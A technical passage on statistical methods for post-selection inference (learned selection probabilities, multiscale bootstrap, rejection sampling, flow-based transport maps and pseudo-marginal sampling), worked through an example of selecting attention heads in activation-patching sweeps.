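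If either label makes up less than 10% of the training set, they duplicate its examples until it reaches at least 20%. This helps training but changes the probabilities the classifier learns. If every positive example appears k times, the learned odds of selection are k times too high and must be divided by k before computing π. When the selector almost never returns the observed result, duplication is not enough.

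Learning the selection probability from whole datasets is statistically harder than learning it along a line. Markovic and colleagues fit a curve in one variable, whereas Liu and colleagues' classifier takes the entire summary statistic as input, which is 50 numbers in this example. Nearly all the bootstrap datasets also lie off the line on which the test needs π. The choice of summary statistic therefore matters, and Liu and colleagues warn that superfluous information in it can reduce power.

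Their grid has 100 points within 10 standard errors on either side of the estimate, so neighbouring points are 0.2 standard errors apart. This is rather coarse when the selection probability changes abruptly. In the running example, the corrected p-value on such a grid would be 0.38 instead of 0.35, even if π were known perfectly. A finer grid adds almost no computation, because evaluating a trained classifier requires no further runs of the selector.

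The paper proves that the intervals reach their nominal coverage in large samples if the estimates are close to normal, the bootstrap reproduces their distribution, π changes smoothly near the observed data, and the classifier estimates π well.

### Hard cuts, smooth cuts and the length of intervals

The patching example has so far had a hard cut at x = 0.078. *On the length of post-model-selection confidence intervals conditional on polyhedral constraints* (Kivaranovic and Leeb, 2018) proves that the expected length of the interval is infinite whenever the set of values that lead to selection has an upper or a lower limit. Each interval is finite and many are short, but very long ones are common enough to make the average diverge. If one interval in 100 is longer than L, then one in 1,000 is longer than about 10L.

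Kivaranovic and Leeb also found that the interval's length stays bounded if the selected values extend without limit in both directions. Suppose the researcher running a patching sweep ranks heads by the absolute value of their mean effect, and 0.095 is still the second-highest. The head is then selected if x is at least 0.078 or at most −0.112. Their bound adds the width of the gap between those two values to the length of the naive interval, so a 90% interval is at most about 0.34 long. If she ranks by the signed mean instead, the interval's length has no limit.

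Liu and colleagues' remedy for the hard cut is to hold less of the data fixed, which they call marginalizing. In the example, the remainder U contains the rivals' means, whose distribution depends on their unknown true effects. Those have to stay fixed. But U also contains the difference V between the winner's first-stage mean and its pooled mean, which was 0.017. Both means estimate the same target, so V has mean 0 whatever the target is. Its variance is 1/400 − 1/500 = 0.0005, which gives a standard deviation of 0.0224. Since this distribution is completely known, one can average over V instead of fixing it:

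π(x) = P(x + V ≥ 0.095) = Φ((x − 0.095) / 0.0224).

Now π rises gradually, from 0.22 at x = 0.078 to 0.55 at the observed estimate of 0.098 and 0.98 at 0.14. With no true effect, the head is selected with probability 0.0287, and it is selected with a pooled mean of at least 0.098 with probability 0.0108. The p-value is the second probability divided by the first, 0.375.

| Test | One-sided p-value | 90% interval for the head's effect | Length |
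|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | 0.014 | 0.024 to 0.172 | 0.15 |
| Hard cut (V fixed) | 0.350 | −0.205 to 0.161 | 0.37 |
| Smooth cut (averaged over V) | 0.375 | −0.114 to 0.142 | 0.26 |
| Fresh prompts only | 0.382 | −0.134 to 0.194 | 0.33 |

The p-value hardly changes, but the interval shrinks by almost a third. With the hard cut, the interval is longer than the one from the 100 fresh prompts alone, although it uses five times as many prompts. Even a head with a strongly negative effect would have an estimate just above the cut on the rare occasions when it was selected, so the observed estimate cannot rule out such effects.

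The smooth cut always gives a shorter interval than splitting the data in the same proportions and testing on the fresh prompts. Kivaranovic and Leeb (2020) proved in *A (tight) upper bound for the length of confidence intervals* that when a share δ of the data drives the selection and all of the data enter the test, the interval is always less than 1/√(1 − δ) times as long as the naive one. Here δ is 0.8, so the factor is 2.24 and the limit is 0.33, exactly the length of the interval from fresh prompts.

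A researcher without a second stage can get a similar guarantee by adding noise to the effects before she selects a head, though the noise will sometimes make her select a worse one. If the noise has the same variance as the data, Kivaranovic and Leeb's bound on the interval length is √2 ≈ 1.41 times the naive length.

Marginalizing requires an adjustment when π comes from bootstrap runs. The bootstrap draws from the observed prompts, in which the winner's first-stage mean is 0.017 above its pooled mean. V therefore varies around 0.017 in the bootstrap datasets instead of around 0, even though the head's first-stage advantage was luck. Liu and colleagues correct this by subtracting the observed value. Without the subtraction, the p-value in the example would be 0.22.

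### Conditioning on one component or on the whole set

A selector often returns several components, and the researcher then has to decide what counts as the same result. She could require the identical set, or only that the set contain the head she is testing. The choice depends on the target. A head's mean patching effect does not depend on which other heads she selected, so she need only condition on that head's selection. The joint effect of a set of heads is defined only once the set is known, so a test of it has to condition on the set.

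*More powerful post-selection inference, with application to the Lasso* (2018) made this argument for regression. If the analyst decided in advance to measure each predictor by its coefficient in the regression on all predictors, a test of one coefficient needs to condition only on that predictor's selection. For the lasso, selection means that the predictor's inner product with the response exceeds a cutoff. Earlier methods conditioned on the whole selected set and often on the signs as well, which *Exact Post-Selection Inference for Sequential Regression Procedures* (2014) attributes entirely to computational convenience.

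For a top-5 list of independent heads, it makes no difference whether we condition on the whole selected set or only on the selection of the head under test. With the other heads held fixed, the list changes only when that head drops out. The choice matters when one head's estimate affects whether others are selected. Suppose a researcher adds heads in order of their effect, largest first, until the effects sum to at least 2.4, and the largest effects are 1.2, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.2. She selects the first three, which sum to 2.5. Now let the top head's estimate vary. Above 1.7 she would need only one other head, and below 1.1 she would need a fourth, so conditioning on the whole set restricts the estimate to the range from 1.1 to 1.7. But she would have selected this head at any value above 0.2, so conditioning only on its selection leaves a range that begins far below the estimate, and the test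 needs hardly any correction.

When π comes from repeated runs, the researcher can switch to the weaker condition by changing only the rule for the label. In a lasso experiment in the 2022 version of their paper, Liu and colleagues got 95% intervals with a length of 1.34 when they conditioned on the exact set. The length fell to 0.47 when they required only that the new set contain the old one, and to 0.43 when they conditioned on one predictor at a time.

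They found a larger gap for an analyst who compares two groups, adds observations until the difference between them is significant, and then wants an interval for that difference. The intervals had an average length of 2.73 when they conditioned on the exact stage at which the test first succeeded, and 0.35 when they conditioned on success at or before that stage. Researchers who keep adding prompts until a head's effect is significant face the same choice of what to condition on.

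### Coverage in the simulations

The 2023 version repeats each experiment 200 times with a target coverage of 90% and shows most results in plots. The drop-the-losers experiment resembles the patching example. It has 50 groups with no true effect, with 100 to 400 observations per group in the first stage and a quarter as many for the winner in the second. The naive intervals had coverage far below 90%. Intervals from the second stage alone had the right coverage but were the longest. Both versions of the learned method also had the right coverage, and the marginalized version gave the shorter intervals.

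The average length of the intervals with a hard cut may be unreliable. The expected length is infinite, so an average over 200 repetitions is a poor estimate of it. The classifier may also have shortened the intervals, because its output is a small positive number where the true π is zero.

Liu and colleagues used the lasso to select predictors on a random 80% of the data. Their intervals had the right coverage and were about as long as those from a maximum-likelihood method designed for the lasso. They then applied the same procedure to the knockoff filter, which adds an artificial copy of each predictor and keeps only predictors that clearly outperform their copies. They had considered inference after this selector infeasible, but the learned intervals again had the right coverage, while the naive ones did not.

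The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure selects among many p-values to limit the expected share of false findings. In the experiment that used it, with 20 treatments, the naive intervals did worst when the true effects were weak. In the last experiment, an analyst adds observations until a test succeeds. The naive intervals almost never contained zero when there was no true difference between the groups. The learned intervals reached their nominal coverage at every effect size.

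The 2022 version gives numbers for similar experiments, this time with a target of 95%.

| Selection step | Naive coverage | Learned coverage | Naive length | Learned length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lasso on a first batch of data, null case | 91.3% | 94.6% | 0.36 | 0.74 |
| The same for logistic regression | 88.1% | 94.6% | 0.76 | 1.10 |
| Benjamini–Hochberg, no true effects, lenient level | 47.6% | 94.6% | 0.39 | 0.65 |
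| Benjamini–Hochberg, strict level | 0.0% | 94.9% | 0.39 | 0.72 |
| Autocorrelation, reported only if a test statistic is at least 2.2 | 0.0% | 95.5% | 0.17 | 0.46 |
| Repeated testing with a tiny true difference | 72.9% | 97.0% | 0.27 | 0.35 |

Naive intervals do worse as selection gets stricter. At the strict Benjamini–Hochberg level they never covered the true mean, because an observed mean had to be far from the true one to pass. The first lasso experiment had 100 observations in the first batch and 20 in the second. Intervals from the second batch alone had a length of 1.03, and Lee and colleagues' exact method, applied to the first batch alone, gave 1.23. The learned intervals were shorter, at 0.74, because they used both batches.

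The classifier, a three-layer network, had difficulty learning one of the selection rules. In this rule, Liu and colleagues divided 50 hypotheses into five families, kept each family whose smallest p-value was below 0.05, and then applied the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure within the families they had kept. The network had worked for a rule based on each family's median p-value. For the smallest p-value, they returned to the earlier approach of varying only the mean under test along a grid and running the selector at each point. This restored the coverage, but the intervals had lengths of 1.1 to 1.3, compared with 0.39 for the naive ones.

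This result is relevant to patching sweeps, since picking the best of many heads also depends on an extreme value. Extreme values are not always a problem, because the network learned to predict the winner among 50 groups in the drop-the-losers experiment. The classifier is also needed only for selectors that require real prompts. When a selector can run on a table of recorded effects, we can move along the line instead.

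### Checking the fitted probability

A researcher with a black-box selector has no exact answer to compare the approximation with, so Liu and colleagues propose a check that uses only further bootstrap runs. If f is the correct density of an estimate after selection, the area under f below the estimate is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. This area is called a pivot because its distribution is known. Liu and colleagues draw bootstrap datasets until the selector has returned the observed result a set number of times. For each dataset that gave that result, they compute the pivot from the fitted π, with θ set to the original estimate, which is the true value for the bootstrap data. If the pivots are far from uniform, something in the approximation is wrong.

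They computed 300 pivots in the drop-the-losers experiment. The pivots closely followed the uniform distribution with the learned π, but clearly did not when π was set to 1 everywhere, which amounts to the naive test. The check needs more runs than pivots because a dataset counts only if the selector returns the observed result. If that happens one time in five, 300 pivots take about 1,500 runs. The researcher should also use new bootstrap datasets, since a classifier that has memorized its training set would seem more accurate on that set than it really is.

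The check can miss errors. With 300 pivots, a standard test of uniformity detects a discrepancy only if the two distribution functions differ by about 0.08 somewhere. The check also pools pivots from datasets with many different remainders, so errors in opposite directions can cancel, and it can pass even when the p-value is wrong for the remainder that was observed.

A more serious weakness is that the check tests π mainly near the original estimate, where the bootstrap datasets lie, while a test of θ = 0 depends on π at much lower estimates. Suppose the classifier in the running example, with its hard cut, is exactly right above 0.078 but outputs 0.01 instead of 0 everywhere below. In the bootstrap, where θ is 0.098, the error adds only about half a percent to the area under φ · π, too little for 300 pivots to reveal. When θ is 0, most of the area under φ lies below the cut, so the same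 error lowers the p-value from 0.35 to 0.28. The lower end of the 90% interval moves from −0.205 to about −0.046.

She can guard against this by training the classifier on more datasets with low estimates. In a patching sweep, for example, she could subtract a constant from every recorded effect of the winning head before drawing some of the bootstrap samples. This does not bias π as long as the summary statistic contains everything the selector uses, because the probability of selection at a given value of Z is then the same however she generated the dataset.

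Some errors pass the check because they affect the fitted π and the pivots in the same way. If the researcher marginalizes and forgets to subtract the observed value of V, the p-value is 0.22 instead of 0.375, but the pivots are still uniform because V does vary around 0.017 in the bootstrap world. The check also misses the error if her 400 prompts come from only 20 templates and she resamples them as though they were independent. The bootstrap then understates how much the means vary, and the check draws its datasets in the same way.

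## The multiscale bootstrap: inferring the selection boundary from selection frequencies

The multiscale bootstrap needs only a count of how often the selector returns the same result, whereas the classifier has to learn how π depends on every number in the summary statistic. The researcher makes this count on bootstrap samples larger and smaller than her dataset, and the change in frequency with sample size shows how close the data came to a different selection. *Selective inference after feature selection via multiscale bootstrap* (Terada and Shimodaira, 2022) applies the idea to regression.

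The method comes from evolutionary biology, where researchers use the bootstrap to judge how strongly genetic sequences support a proposed family tree. *Selective Inference for Testing Trees and Edges in Phylogenetics* (Shimodaira and Terada, 2019) adapted it to trees that biologists single out after seeing the data. Clustering raises the same problem. *Selective inference for the problem of regions via multiscale bootstrap* (Terada and Shimodaira, 2017) analyses 73 lung-tissue samples, for which a clustering algorithm reports 71 groups out of about 9 × 10²¹ possible ones. It is generally hard to write down when such an algorithm would report a particular group.

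### Regions, scales and z-values

The theory represents the whole dataset as a point y in a space where the sampling noise is normal, with variance 1 in every direction. In a patching sweep with independent heads, the coordinates of y are the heads' mean effects divided by their standard errors. For other selectors, the researcher only has to assume that some transformation of the data gives noise of this form. She doesn't need to find the transformation, because the counts are the same in any coordinates.

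The hypothesis region H is the set of true means for which the null hypothesis holds. If the null hypothesis is that a head has no positive effect, H is the half of the space where that head's true mean is at most zero, so its boundary is flat. The selection region S is the set of points y for which the selector returns the observed result.

The selective p-value depends on two signed distances. The distance from H to the data, z_H, is the estimate divided by its standard error when H is a half-space. The distance from the data to the boundary of S, z_S, is negative because the data lie inside S. If the two boundaries are flat and parallel, the p-value is

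p = Φ(−z_H) / Φ(−(z_H + z_S)).

This is the truncated normal test again. In the drop-the-losers example, the estimate was 2.191 standard errors above zero and the cut was at 1.744, so z_S is −0.447 and the p-value is 0.35, as before.

When nobody knows where the boundary of S lies, the bootstrap can estimate z_S. Suppose the researcher draws bootstrap samples of n′ prompts from her n prompts. The scale is r = n/n′, so a sample of half the original size has scale 2. The bootstrap points scatter around y with variance r in every direction. Let f(r) be the share of these samples on which the selector returns the observed result. The normalized bootstrap z-value is

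ψ(r) = −√r · Φ⁻¹(f(r)).

If the boundary is flat and y lies a distance d inside it, then f(r) = Φ(d/√r), so ψ(r) equals −d at every scale. If the boundary curves, a wider scatter reaches parts of it that have bent further away from the flat surface. The average size of this bend grows in proportion to the variance of the scatter, so

ψ(r) ≈ −d + c·r,

where c measures the boundary's curvature. The researcher fits a straight line to the z-values and reads off its height at r = 0, which would correspond to an infinitely large bootstrap sample. That height is her estimate of z_S.

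### An example with invented frequencies

Suppose a selector picks a head using 400 prompts, and the head's mean effect is 2.8 standard errors above zero. The researcher reruns the selector on bootstrap samples of three sizes. The selection frequencies below are invented.

| Bootstrap sample | Scale r | Share of runs that select the same head | ψ(r) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 prompts | 0.5 | 0.931 | −1.05 |
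| 400 prompts | 1 | 0.816 | −0.90 |
| 200 prompts | 2 | 0.664 | −0.60 |

The three z-values lie on the line −1.2 + 0.3r, so z_S, the intercept, is −1.2. The selective p-value is Φ(−2.8) / Φ(−1.6) = 0.0026 / 0.0548, or about 0.047. The naive p-value is 0.0026. If she used only the ordinary bootstrap, at scale 1, she would take z_S to be −0.90 and get a p-value of 0.089.

As with a learned π, a confidence interval takes no further runs, because only z_H changes with the assumed true effect.

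The extrapolation magnifies the random error in the frequencies. With 1,000 runs at each scale, z_S in this example has a standard error of about 0.06, enough to move the p-value between roughly 0.042 and 0.052. With 10,000 runs, the range is 0.045 to 0.048. Terada and Shimodaira recommend several thousand runs per scale and found that the choice of scales made little difference. *The evolution of paralogous enzymes MAT and MATX within the Euglenida* leaves out the results of an older version of the method, which did not correct for selection, because repeated runs on the same data gave very different p-values.

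### Curved hypotheses and a sample size of minus n

The researcher may want to know whether the selected head has the largest effect. The null hypothesis H is then that some other head's effect is at least as large, and the boundary of H is no longer flat. She can count how often the bootstrap points fall in H and fit a line t + γr, where t is the distance from H to the data and γ is the curvature of H's boundary.

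When the boundary is curved, the distance t is a biased measure of the evidence, because it averages about γ instead of 0 when the true mean lies on the boundary. The correct value of z_H is therefore t − γ, which is the height of the fitted line at r = −1. *Frequentist and Bayesian measures of confidence via multiscale bootstrap* (2008) notes that a bootstrap sample at this scale would need a size of −n, so no one can draw one. Terada and Shimodaira (2017) prove that reading z_H at −1 and z_S at 0 gives a selective error rate within order 1/n of the nominal level, provided that both boundaries are smooth and nearly parallel.

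Extrapolating this far makes the result sensitive to the fitted curve. For one cluster in the lung data, the uncorrected p-value was 0.23 with a linear extrapolation and 0.05 with a quadratic one. Claims about a single head's mean effect avoid this problem because H is flat and only z_S has to be extrapolated.

### Changing the scale without changing the selector

The calculation assumes that S stays the same at every scale. This assumption fails in regression, because the lasso with a fixed penalty behaves differently on 25 observations than on 100. Terada and Shimodaira therefore keep the sample size fixed. They fit a regression on all predictors, resample its residuals, multiply them by √r and add them back to the fitted values.

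A patching sweep that compares means can use bootstrap samples of any size, but this doesn't work for a sweep that keeps heads whose t-statistic exceeds a cutoff, because a larger sample raises the t-statistic of any head with a positive mean. For such a sweep, the researcher could draw the mean effects from a normal distribution, with their covariance multiplied by r, and compute the t-statistics as if there were always 400 prompts.

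How to apply the multiscale bootstrap is less clear when the selector trains a sparse autoencoder on the test sentences. A smaller sample would give a worse dictionary, so the selection frequency would reflect training quality as well as the distance to the boundary. Text also has no residuals to rescale.

Varying the training seed from run to run causes another difficulty, because the selection frequency then stays strictly between 0 and 1 even as the scale shrinks, and ψ(r) goes to 0 whatever the distance. Terada and Shimodaira fixed the starting values to deal with a similar problem in selection methods that can settle on different solutions. A researcher could fix the seed in the same way, but her p-value would then be conditional on that seed.

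### Error rates in the simulations

Terada and Shimodaira simulated 2,000 datasets with 50 observations and 25 predictors, of which 5 had real effects. They ran 10,000 bootstrap runs at each of 11 scales from 0.5 to 1.5, or 110,000 runs per dataset. They used the same runs to test all the selected predictors in a dataset, testing each at the 5% level, conditional on its own selection and sign.

For the lasso, where an exact test exists, the multiscale test rejected true null hypotheses about 5% of the time. The next experiments used MCP and SCAD, for which no exact test was available. Both are relatives of the lasso whose penalties stop growing once a coefficient is large.

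| Selector | Observations | Multiscale bootstrap | Ordinary bootstrap |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCP | 50 | 4.62% | 3.45% |
| SCAD | 50 | 4.62% | 3.52% |
| MCP | 100 | 5.16% | 5.02% |

Each of the 20 null predictors was selected in about 250 datasets, so every rate is based on roughly 5,000 tests and has a standard error of about 0.3 percentage points. The multiscale rates are compatible with 5%. The ordinary bootstrap rejected too rarely with 50 observations but did as well as the multiscale bootstrap with 100, which suggests that the boundary is nearly flat in larger samples.

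*More Powerful Selective Kernel Tests for Feature Selection* (Lim, Yamada and colleagues, 2019) applies the method to a rule that keeps the top k features. It ranks features by how much their distributions differ between two groups and tests each one conditional on its being in the top k. It draws the scores directly from a fitted normal distribution at ten scales instead of resampling the data. The experiments add 30 artificial features to each of three real datasets, run 100 trials, and compare the method with an earlier test that conditions on the whole selected set.

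| Dataset | False positives, multiscale | Power, multiscale | Power, whole set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pulsars | 5.6% | 99% | 75% |
| Heart disease | 4.9% | 59% | 36% |
| Wine | 5.7% | 75% | 57% |

The power figures are calculated as if every original feature were a real difference, which may not be true. As with the top-5 list of heads, conditioning on the whole set loses no power when the scores are independent. When they are correlated, moving one score also moves the others, and two of those may change places and alter the set. A top-k sweep that patches every head on the same prompts could therefore also gain power from conditioning on less than the whole set.

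### Slanted boundaries and corners

The simulations with MCP and SCAD probably favoured the method. The predictors were generated independently, so each one's selection depended mainly on its own coefficient, and the boundary of S was roughly parallel to the boundary of H. Terada and Shimodaira warn that the p-value is noticeably biased when the boundaries are not parallel. In a patching sweep, the boundaries are parallel if the researcher keeps every head above a fixed cutoff, but not if she picks the best head.

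Suppose only the winner and the runner-up from the running example compete, and she tests the winner on the 400 first-stage prompts alone. Their means are 2.3 and 1.9 standard errors above zero. With the runner-up's mean fixed, the winner's could fall by 0.4 standard errors before it lost, so the exact p-value is Φ(−2.3) / Φ(−1.9) = 0.37. But the nearest tie between the two heads is 0.4/√2 = 0.28 away, because the winner's mean falls while the runner-up's rises. Bootstrap resamples vary both means, so the method measures this shorter distance and gives a p-value of 0.49.

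The z-values do not reveal the error, because the boundary is flat and ψ(r) is the same at every scale. With two independent heads, the error always makes the p-value too large. If neither head has an effect, a test at the 5% level rejects only about 3% of the time. The boundaries meet at 45 degrees when the heads are independent and at 60 degrees when their correlation is 0.5, so sharing prompts makes the error worse.

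With three or more heads, S also has corners, at points where several heads tie. A corner looks the same at every magnification, so it does not flatten as the sample grows. If three independent heads have exactly equal means, each wins a third of the bootstrap runs at every scale, and ψ(r) = 0.43√r. The true distance to the boundary is 0, but a straight line fitted at scales 0.5, 1 and 2 gives 0.22, which puts the data outside S and makes the p-value larger than 1. If the researcher keeps the top two of the three, the fitted distance is −0.22 and the p-value is too small. A corner can therefore make the test either too cautious or too lenient, depending on k.

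Fitting a curve in √r instead of r gives the right distance in both cases. Terada and Shimodaira suggest fitting several curves, including one designed for corners, and choosing among them by a standard criterion of fit. The √r curve helps less when H has the corner, because √r has no real value at r = −1. For such hypotheses, no exactly unbiased test exists.

One case in their 2017 simulations matches the question of whether the best-looking of three heads is truly the best. At a nominal level of 10%, a double bootstrap, which resamples each bootstrap sample again, rejected 4.2% of the time when the true mean was at the corner, 8.0% when it was one unit of noise to the side, and 10.4% when it was two units to the side. They report that the multiscale test with linear extrapolation behaves similarly. With a smooth boundary instead of a corner, its error rate stayed between 8.9% and 10.3%.

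The proof for smooth boundaries does not cover corners, so Terada and Shimodaira also prove a version that allows them. This version assumes that the boundary stays close to a flat surface near the data, and its error shrinks with the square of the largest departure from flatness. A sweep in which many heads nearly tie may not meet the near-flatness assumption.

### Counting selections or learning π

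The multiscale bootstrap needs no classifier and no choice of summary statistic, but it reduces the selection region to a single distance, whereas a learned π can have several gaps or rise gradually. It also may not save runs. Five scales with 3,000 runs each require 15,000 runs, while Liu and colleagues trained their classifier on 3,000 datasets.

The method also fails when the selector rarely returns the observed result, because a frequency of zero has no finite z-value. Terada and Shimodaira note that this often happens when conditioning on the exact selected set. A researcher who found a circuit of 20 heads might never see the same 20 again in 10,000 runs, but she could still test each head conditional on that head being selected.

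Moving the data along the line is the better choice for a sweep that can run on a table of recorded effects. This search, which Terada and Shimodaira mention as an alternative to their own method, measures the distance to the boundary in the direction that the test requires, so slanted boundaries and corners do not bias it. The multiscale bootstrap is more useful for selectors that must run on real prompts, such as greedy pruning, if selection depends mostly on the tested component's own effect.

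## Sampling the distribution of the data given the selection

The methods so far estimate the selection probability π, or the distance to the selection boundary, and compute the p-value from that estimate. A researcher can instead draw samples from the density after selection and compute the p-value as the share of samples at or beyond the observed estimate. This also works when a test concerns many numbers at once, such as the effects of all the heads in a circuit, for which a grid of values would be far too large.

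### Rejection sampling

Rejection sampling is the simplest way to get these samples. The researcher simulates a dataset under the null hypothesis, runs the selector on it, and keeps the dataset only if the selector returns the observed result. A dataset with estimate x is kept with probability π(x), so the kept estimates follow the density after selection, which is proportional to the ordinary density times π(x).

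In the drop-the-losers example, the researcher draws pooled estimates assuming that the head has no true effect, and keeps those of at least 0.078 because the head still wins with them. About 4% of the draws pass. About 35% of those are at least 0.098, and this share matches the corrected p-value from before.

If C is the overall probability of selection under the null hypothesis, each kept draw takes 1/C runs of the selector on average. Here C is 0.0406, so 1,000 kept draws take about 25,000 runs and give the p-value a standard error of about 0.015. Estimating small p-values takes more draws. If the corrected p-value were 0.0001, 1,000 kept draws would probably include none as large as the observed estimate.

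Fithian and colleagues use the term "data carving" for tests that reuse the information left in the data after selection, and they warn that the cutoffs can be difficult to compute. Rejection sampling replaces that computation with simulation, but it requires simulating data under the null hypothesis, which usually means assuming a model.

Freidling, Zhao and Gao (2024), in *Selective Randomization Inference for Adaptive Experiments*, do not need a model of the data in randomized trials. In their main example, a trial compares a drug with a placebo in patients with high and low genetic risk, then continues with one group or both, depending on the first results. If the drug has no effect on anyone, each patient would have had the same outcome on either treatment. They can therefore reassign the treatments on a computer, work out which groups the trial would have continued with, and keep the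 assignments that lead to the same choice as in the real trial. They count the real assignment as one more draw when they compute the p-value, so it cannot be zero.

When the trial continued with only one group, about one in 150 reassignments passed. One-sided 90% intervals from the naive test covered the true effect 72% of the time when only the high-risk group continued and 80% when only the low-risk group did. Rejection sampling raised coverage to 87% and 93%, respectively. In a patching sweep, the researcher runs every prompt both with and without the patch, so there is no assignment to redraw and she still has to assume a distribution for the effects.

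### Transport maps

Liu and Panigrahi (2025), in *Flexible Selective Inference with Flow-based Transport Maps*, use the kept draws to train a function that undoes the effect of selection. The function turns an estimate that has passed the selection into one distributed as if there had been no selection, so any ordinary test is valid for the result. The inverse of this function is a transport map, which turns the estimate's ordinary distribution into its distribution after selection.

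For a single number, the function only has to match percentiles. In the running example, the estimate is 2.19 standard errors above zero but only at the 65th percentile of the distribution after selection. The 65th percentile of a standard normal distribution is 0.39, so the function moves the estimate from 2.19 to 0.39 standard errors. The ordinary one-sided test then gives the corrected p-value of 0.35.

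With several numbers, percentiles no longer determine the function, so Liu and Panigrahi learn it with a normalizing flow, a chain of simple invertible steps. Each step leaves some of the numbers unchanged and rescales and shifts the others by amounts that small neural networks compute from the unchanged ones. This makes it easy to invert the step and to calculate how much it stretches or compresses space, which is needed to compute the density. They train each 12-step flow on 2,000 kept draws and use 500 more to choose the best version.

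An imperfect map still gives a limited error. Let ε be the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another, between the true distribution after selection and the one that the learned map produces. Liu and Panigrahi prove that

P(reject H₀ | selection) ≤ α + √(ε/2).

Applying an invertible function to both distributions does not change the divergence between them, so the mapped estimate is also within ε of the ordinary distribution. By Pinsker's inequality, the probability of any event, including a rejection, differs between the two distributions by at most √(ε/2).

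The bound is hard to use as a guarantee. To keep the false positive rate of a 5% test below 6%, ε must be at most 0.0002. Even a model of the right form with one unknown parameter, fitted to 2,000 draws, has an expected divergence of about 0.00025, and a flow has many parameters. The actual error may be far smaller than the bound, but we can't determine it from the training loss, which equals the divergence plus an unknown constant. We can use the loss to compare two maps, but not to measure how good either one is.

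The distribution of the data may also depend on nuisance parameters, which are unknown quantities other than the target. Liu and Panigrahi remove them by conditioning on more of the data, as the patching example did by holding the remainder U fixed. In a regression, they fix the part of the response that the selected predictors cannot explain and simulate only the estimated coefficients. To test one coefficient, the researcher can also fix the part of the other estimates that is independent of that coefficient's estimate. The extra conditioning usually makes more draws lead to the same selection, because the fixed part comes from data that did.

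A confidence interval requires a map for every candidate value of the target. Liu and Panigrahi train a single flow that takes the target as an additional input, using target values drawn from around the ordinary estimate. For each value, they simulate up to 100 datasets and move on if none passes the selection. If the chance of selection at some value is 1 in 1,000, a run of 100 datasets has less than a 10% chance of producing a training example. The map is therefore likely to be least accurate at values that rarely lead to selection, which often include zero.

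When only one stage of the selector lacks a formula, the flow can learn that stage alone. Suppose cross-validation chooses the lasso's penalty weight λ, and the lasso then selects predictors. The density of the estimated coefficients after both stages is proportional to a product:

(density given that cross-validation chose this λ) × (probability that the lasso returns this set and these signs at this λ).

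The second factor has a known formula, so the simulated datasets only have to reproduce λ. They do this much more often than they reproduce both λ and the set.

### Splines, principal components and single cells

Liu and Panigrahi tested the method on several models whose complexity depended on the data. In one experiment, cross-validation chose a spline with between 2 and 5 knots, the points where its pieces join. Each dataset had 100 observations, and the predictor was unrelated to the outcome. In 2,000 datasets for which cross-validation chose 5 knots, the estimated coefficients clearly did not follow the normal distribution that the ordinary test assumes. After mapping, they followed it closely. Over 500 simulations, the corrected test controlled the Type I error, while the ordinary F-test did not.

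Another experiment used a series of F-tests to choose the degree of a polynomial, up to 4. The naive intervals had coverage far below 95%, while the corrected ones reached 95%. With the weakest signal, however, only about 100 of the 2,000 simulated datasets led to a polynomial of degree above zero.

They also considered principal components, the directions in which the predictors vary most, as inputs to a logistic regression, and used cross-validation to choose how many to include. They simulated 1,000 datasets at each of three levels of correlation, with 100 observations and 50 predictors unrelated to the outcome. Cross-validation selected at least one principal component in 300 to 400 of them. The corrected intervals reached the target coverage and were only slightly longer than the naive ones.

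Finally, they applied this model to real gene-expression data from 233 immune cells to distinguish memory B cells from naïve B cells. They chose six principal components of 2,000 genes by cross-validation.

| Principal component | Naive p-value | Corrected p-value | Naive 95% interval | Corrected 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | below 0.001 | 0.005 | −1.91 to −0.58 | −1.84 to −0.36 |
| 2 | below 0.001 | 0.001 | −4.12 to −2.38 | −4.59 to −2.68 |
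| 3 | 0.022 | 0.783 | −1.61 to −0.13 | −2.95 to 1.17 |
| 4 | 0.516 | 0.834 | −0.81 to 0.41 | −1.93 to 1.11 |
| 5 | 0.588 | 0.264 | −0.38 to 0.67 | −0.35 to 1.18 |
| 6 | 0.136 | 0.889 | −0.16 to 1.19 | −4.66 to 1.32 |

The third principal component was significant before the correction but not after. The interval for the sixth became more than four times as long. Liu and Panigrahi attribute the longer intervals to the uncertainty from selection. Some of the extra length could also come from error in the learned map, but we cannot check this on real data because the true coefficients are unknown.

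Principal components are learned features, like the latents of a sparse autoencoder, but they depend only on the predictors, which the method holds fixed. Every simulated dataset therefore uses the same components, and only their number can change. This makes the experiment closer to searching a published dictionary than to training a new one.

A researcher who wants a single p-value does not need a flow, because she can compute it by counting kept draws. With 2,000 draws, a p-value of 0.05 has a standard error of about 0.005. The flow is more useful for confidence intervals and for tests of several effects together. Either way, she needs the draws first, and rejection sampling can require a very large number of simulations to produce them. If one simulated dataset in 20,000 reproduces the selection, 2,500 kept draws take 50 million runs.

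### Moving from one accepted value to the next

Rejection sampling starts over after every success. He and Liu (2026), in *Pseudo-marginal Sampling for Selective Inference*, instead start from the observed data, which already led to the selection, and explore from there.

1. Start at the observed estimate x.
2. Propose a nearby value x′.
3. Construct the dataset that has this value and the same remainder as before, and run the selector on it once, with fresh random numbers.
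4. Move to x′ if the selector returns the observed result. Otherwise stay at x and record it again.

The researcher repeats the last three steps thousands of times. The p-value is the share of recorded values, including repeats, that are at least as large as the observed estimate.

The proposals must be balanced with respect to the ordinary density φ, meaning that φ(x)Q(x, x′) = φ(x′)Q(x′, x), where Q(x, x′) is the rate at which the sampler proposes x′ from x. A standard way to achieve this is to add normal noise to x to get x′ and, if φ(x′) < φ(x), discard x′ with probability 1 − φ(x′)/φ(x). When x′ is discarded, the sampler stays at x and does not need to run the selector.

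To see why the sampler has the right target, suppose that x already follows the density after selection, f(x) = φ(x)π(x)/C. The rate of moves from x to x′ is

f(x) · Q(x, x′) · π(x′) = φ(x)Q(x, x′) · π(x)π(x′) / C.

Swapping x and x′ does not change the right-hand side, because the proposals are balanced. Moves from x to x′ are therefore exactly as common as moves back, and the density f stays the same from step to step.

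Suppose the data can take only two values, A and B, which are equally likely before selection. The selection probability is 0.1 at A and 0.8 at B, and the sampler proposes the other value half the time. It then moves from A to B with probability 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 and from B to A with probability 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05. The moves balance when the sampler spends eight times as long at B as at A. This is the correct ratio, and the sampler reaches it without the researcher knowing either selection probability.

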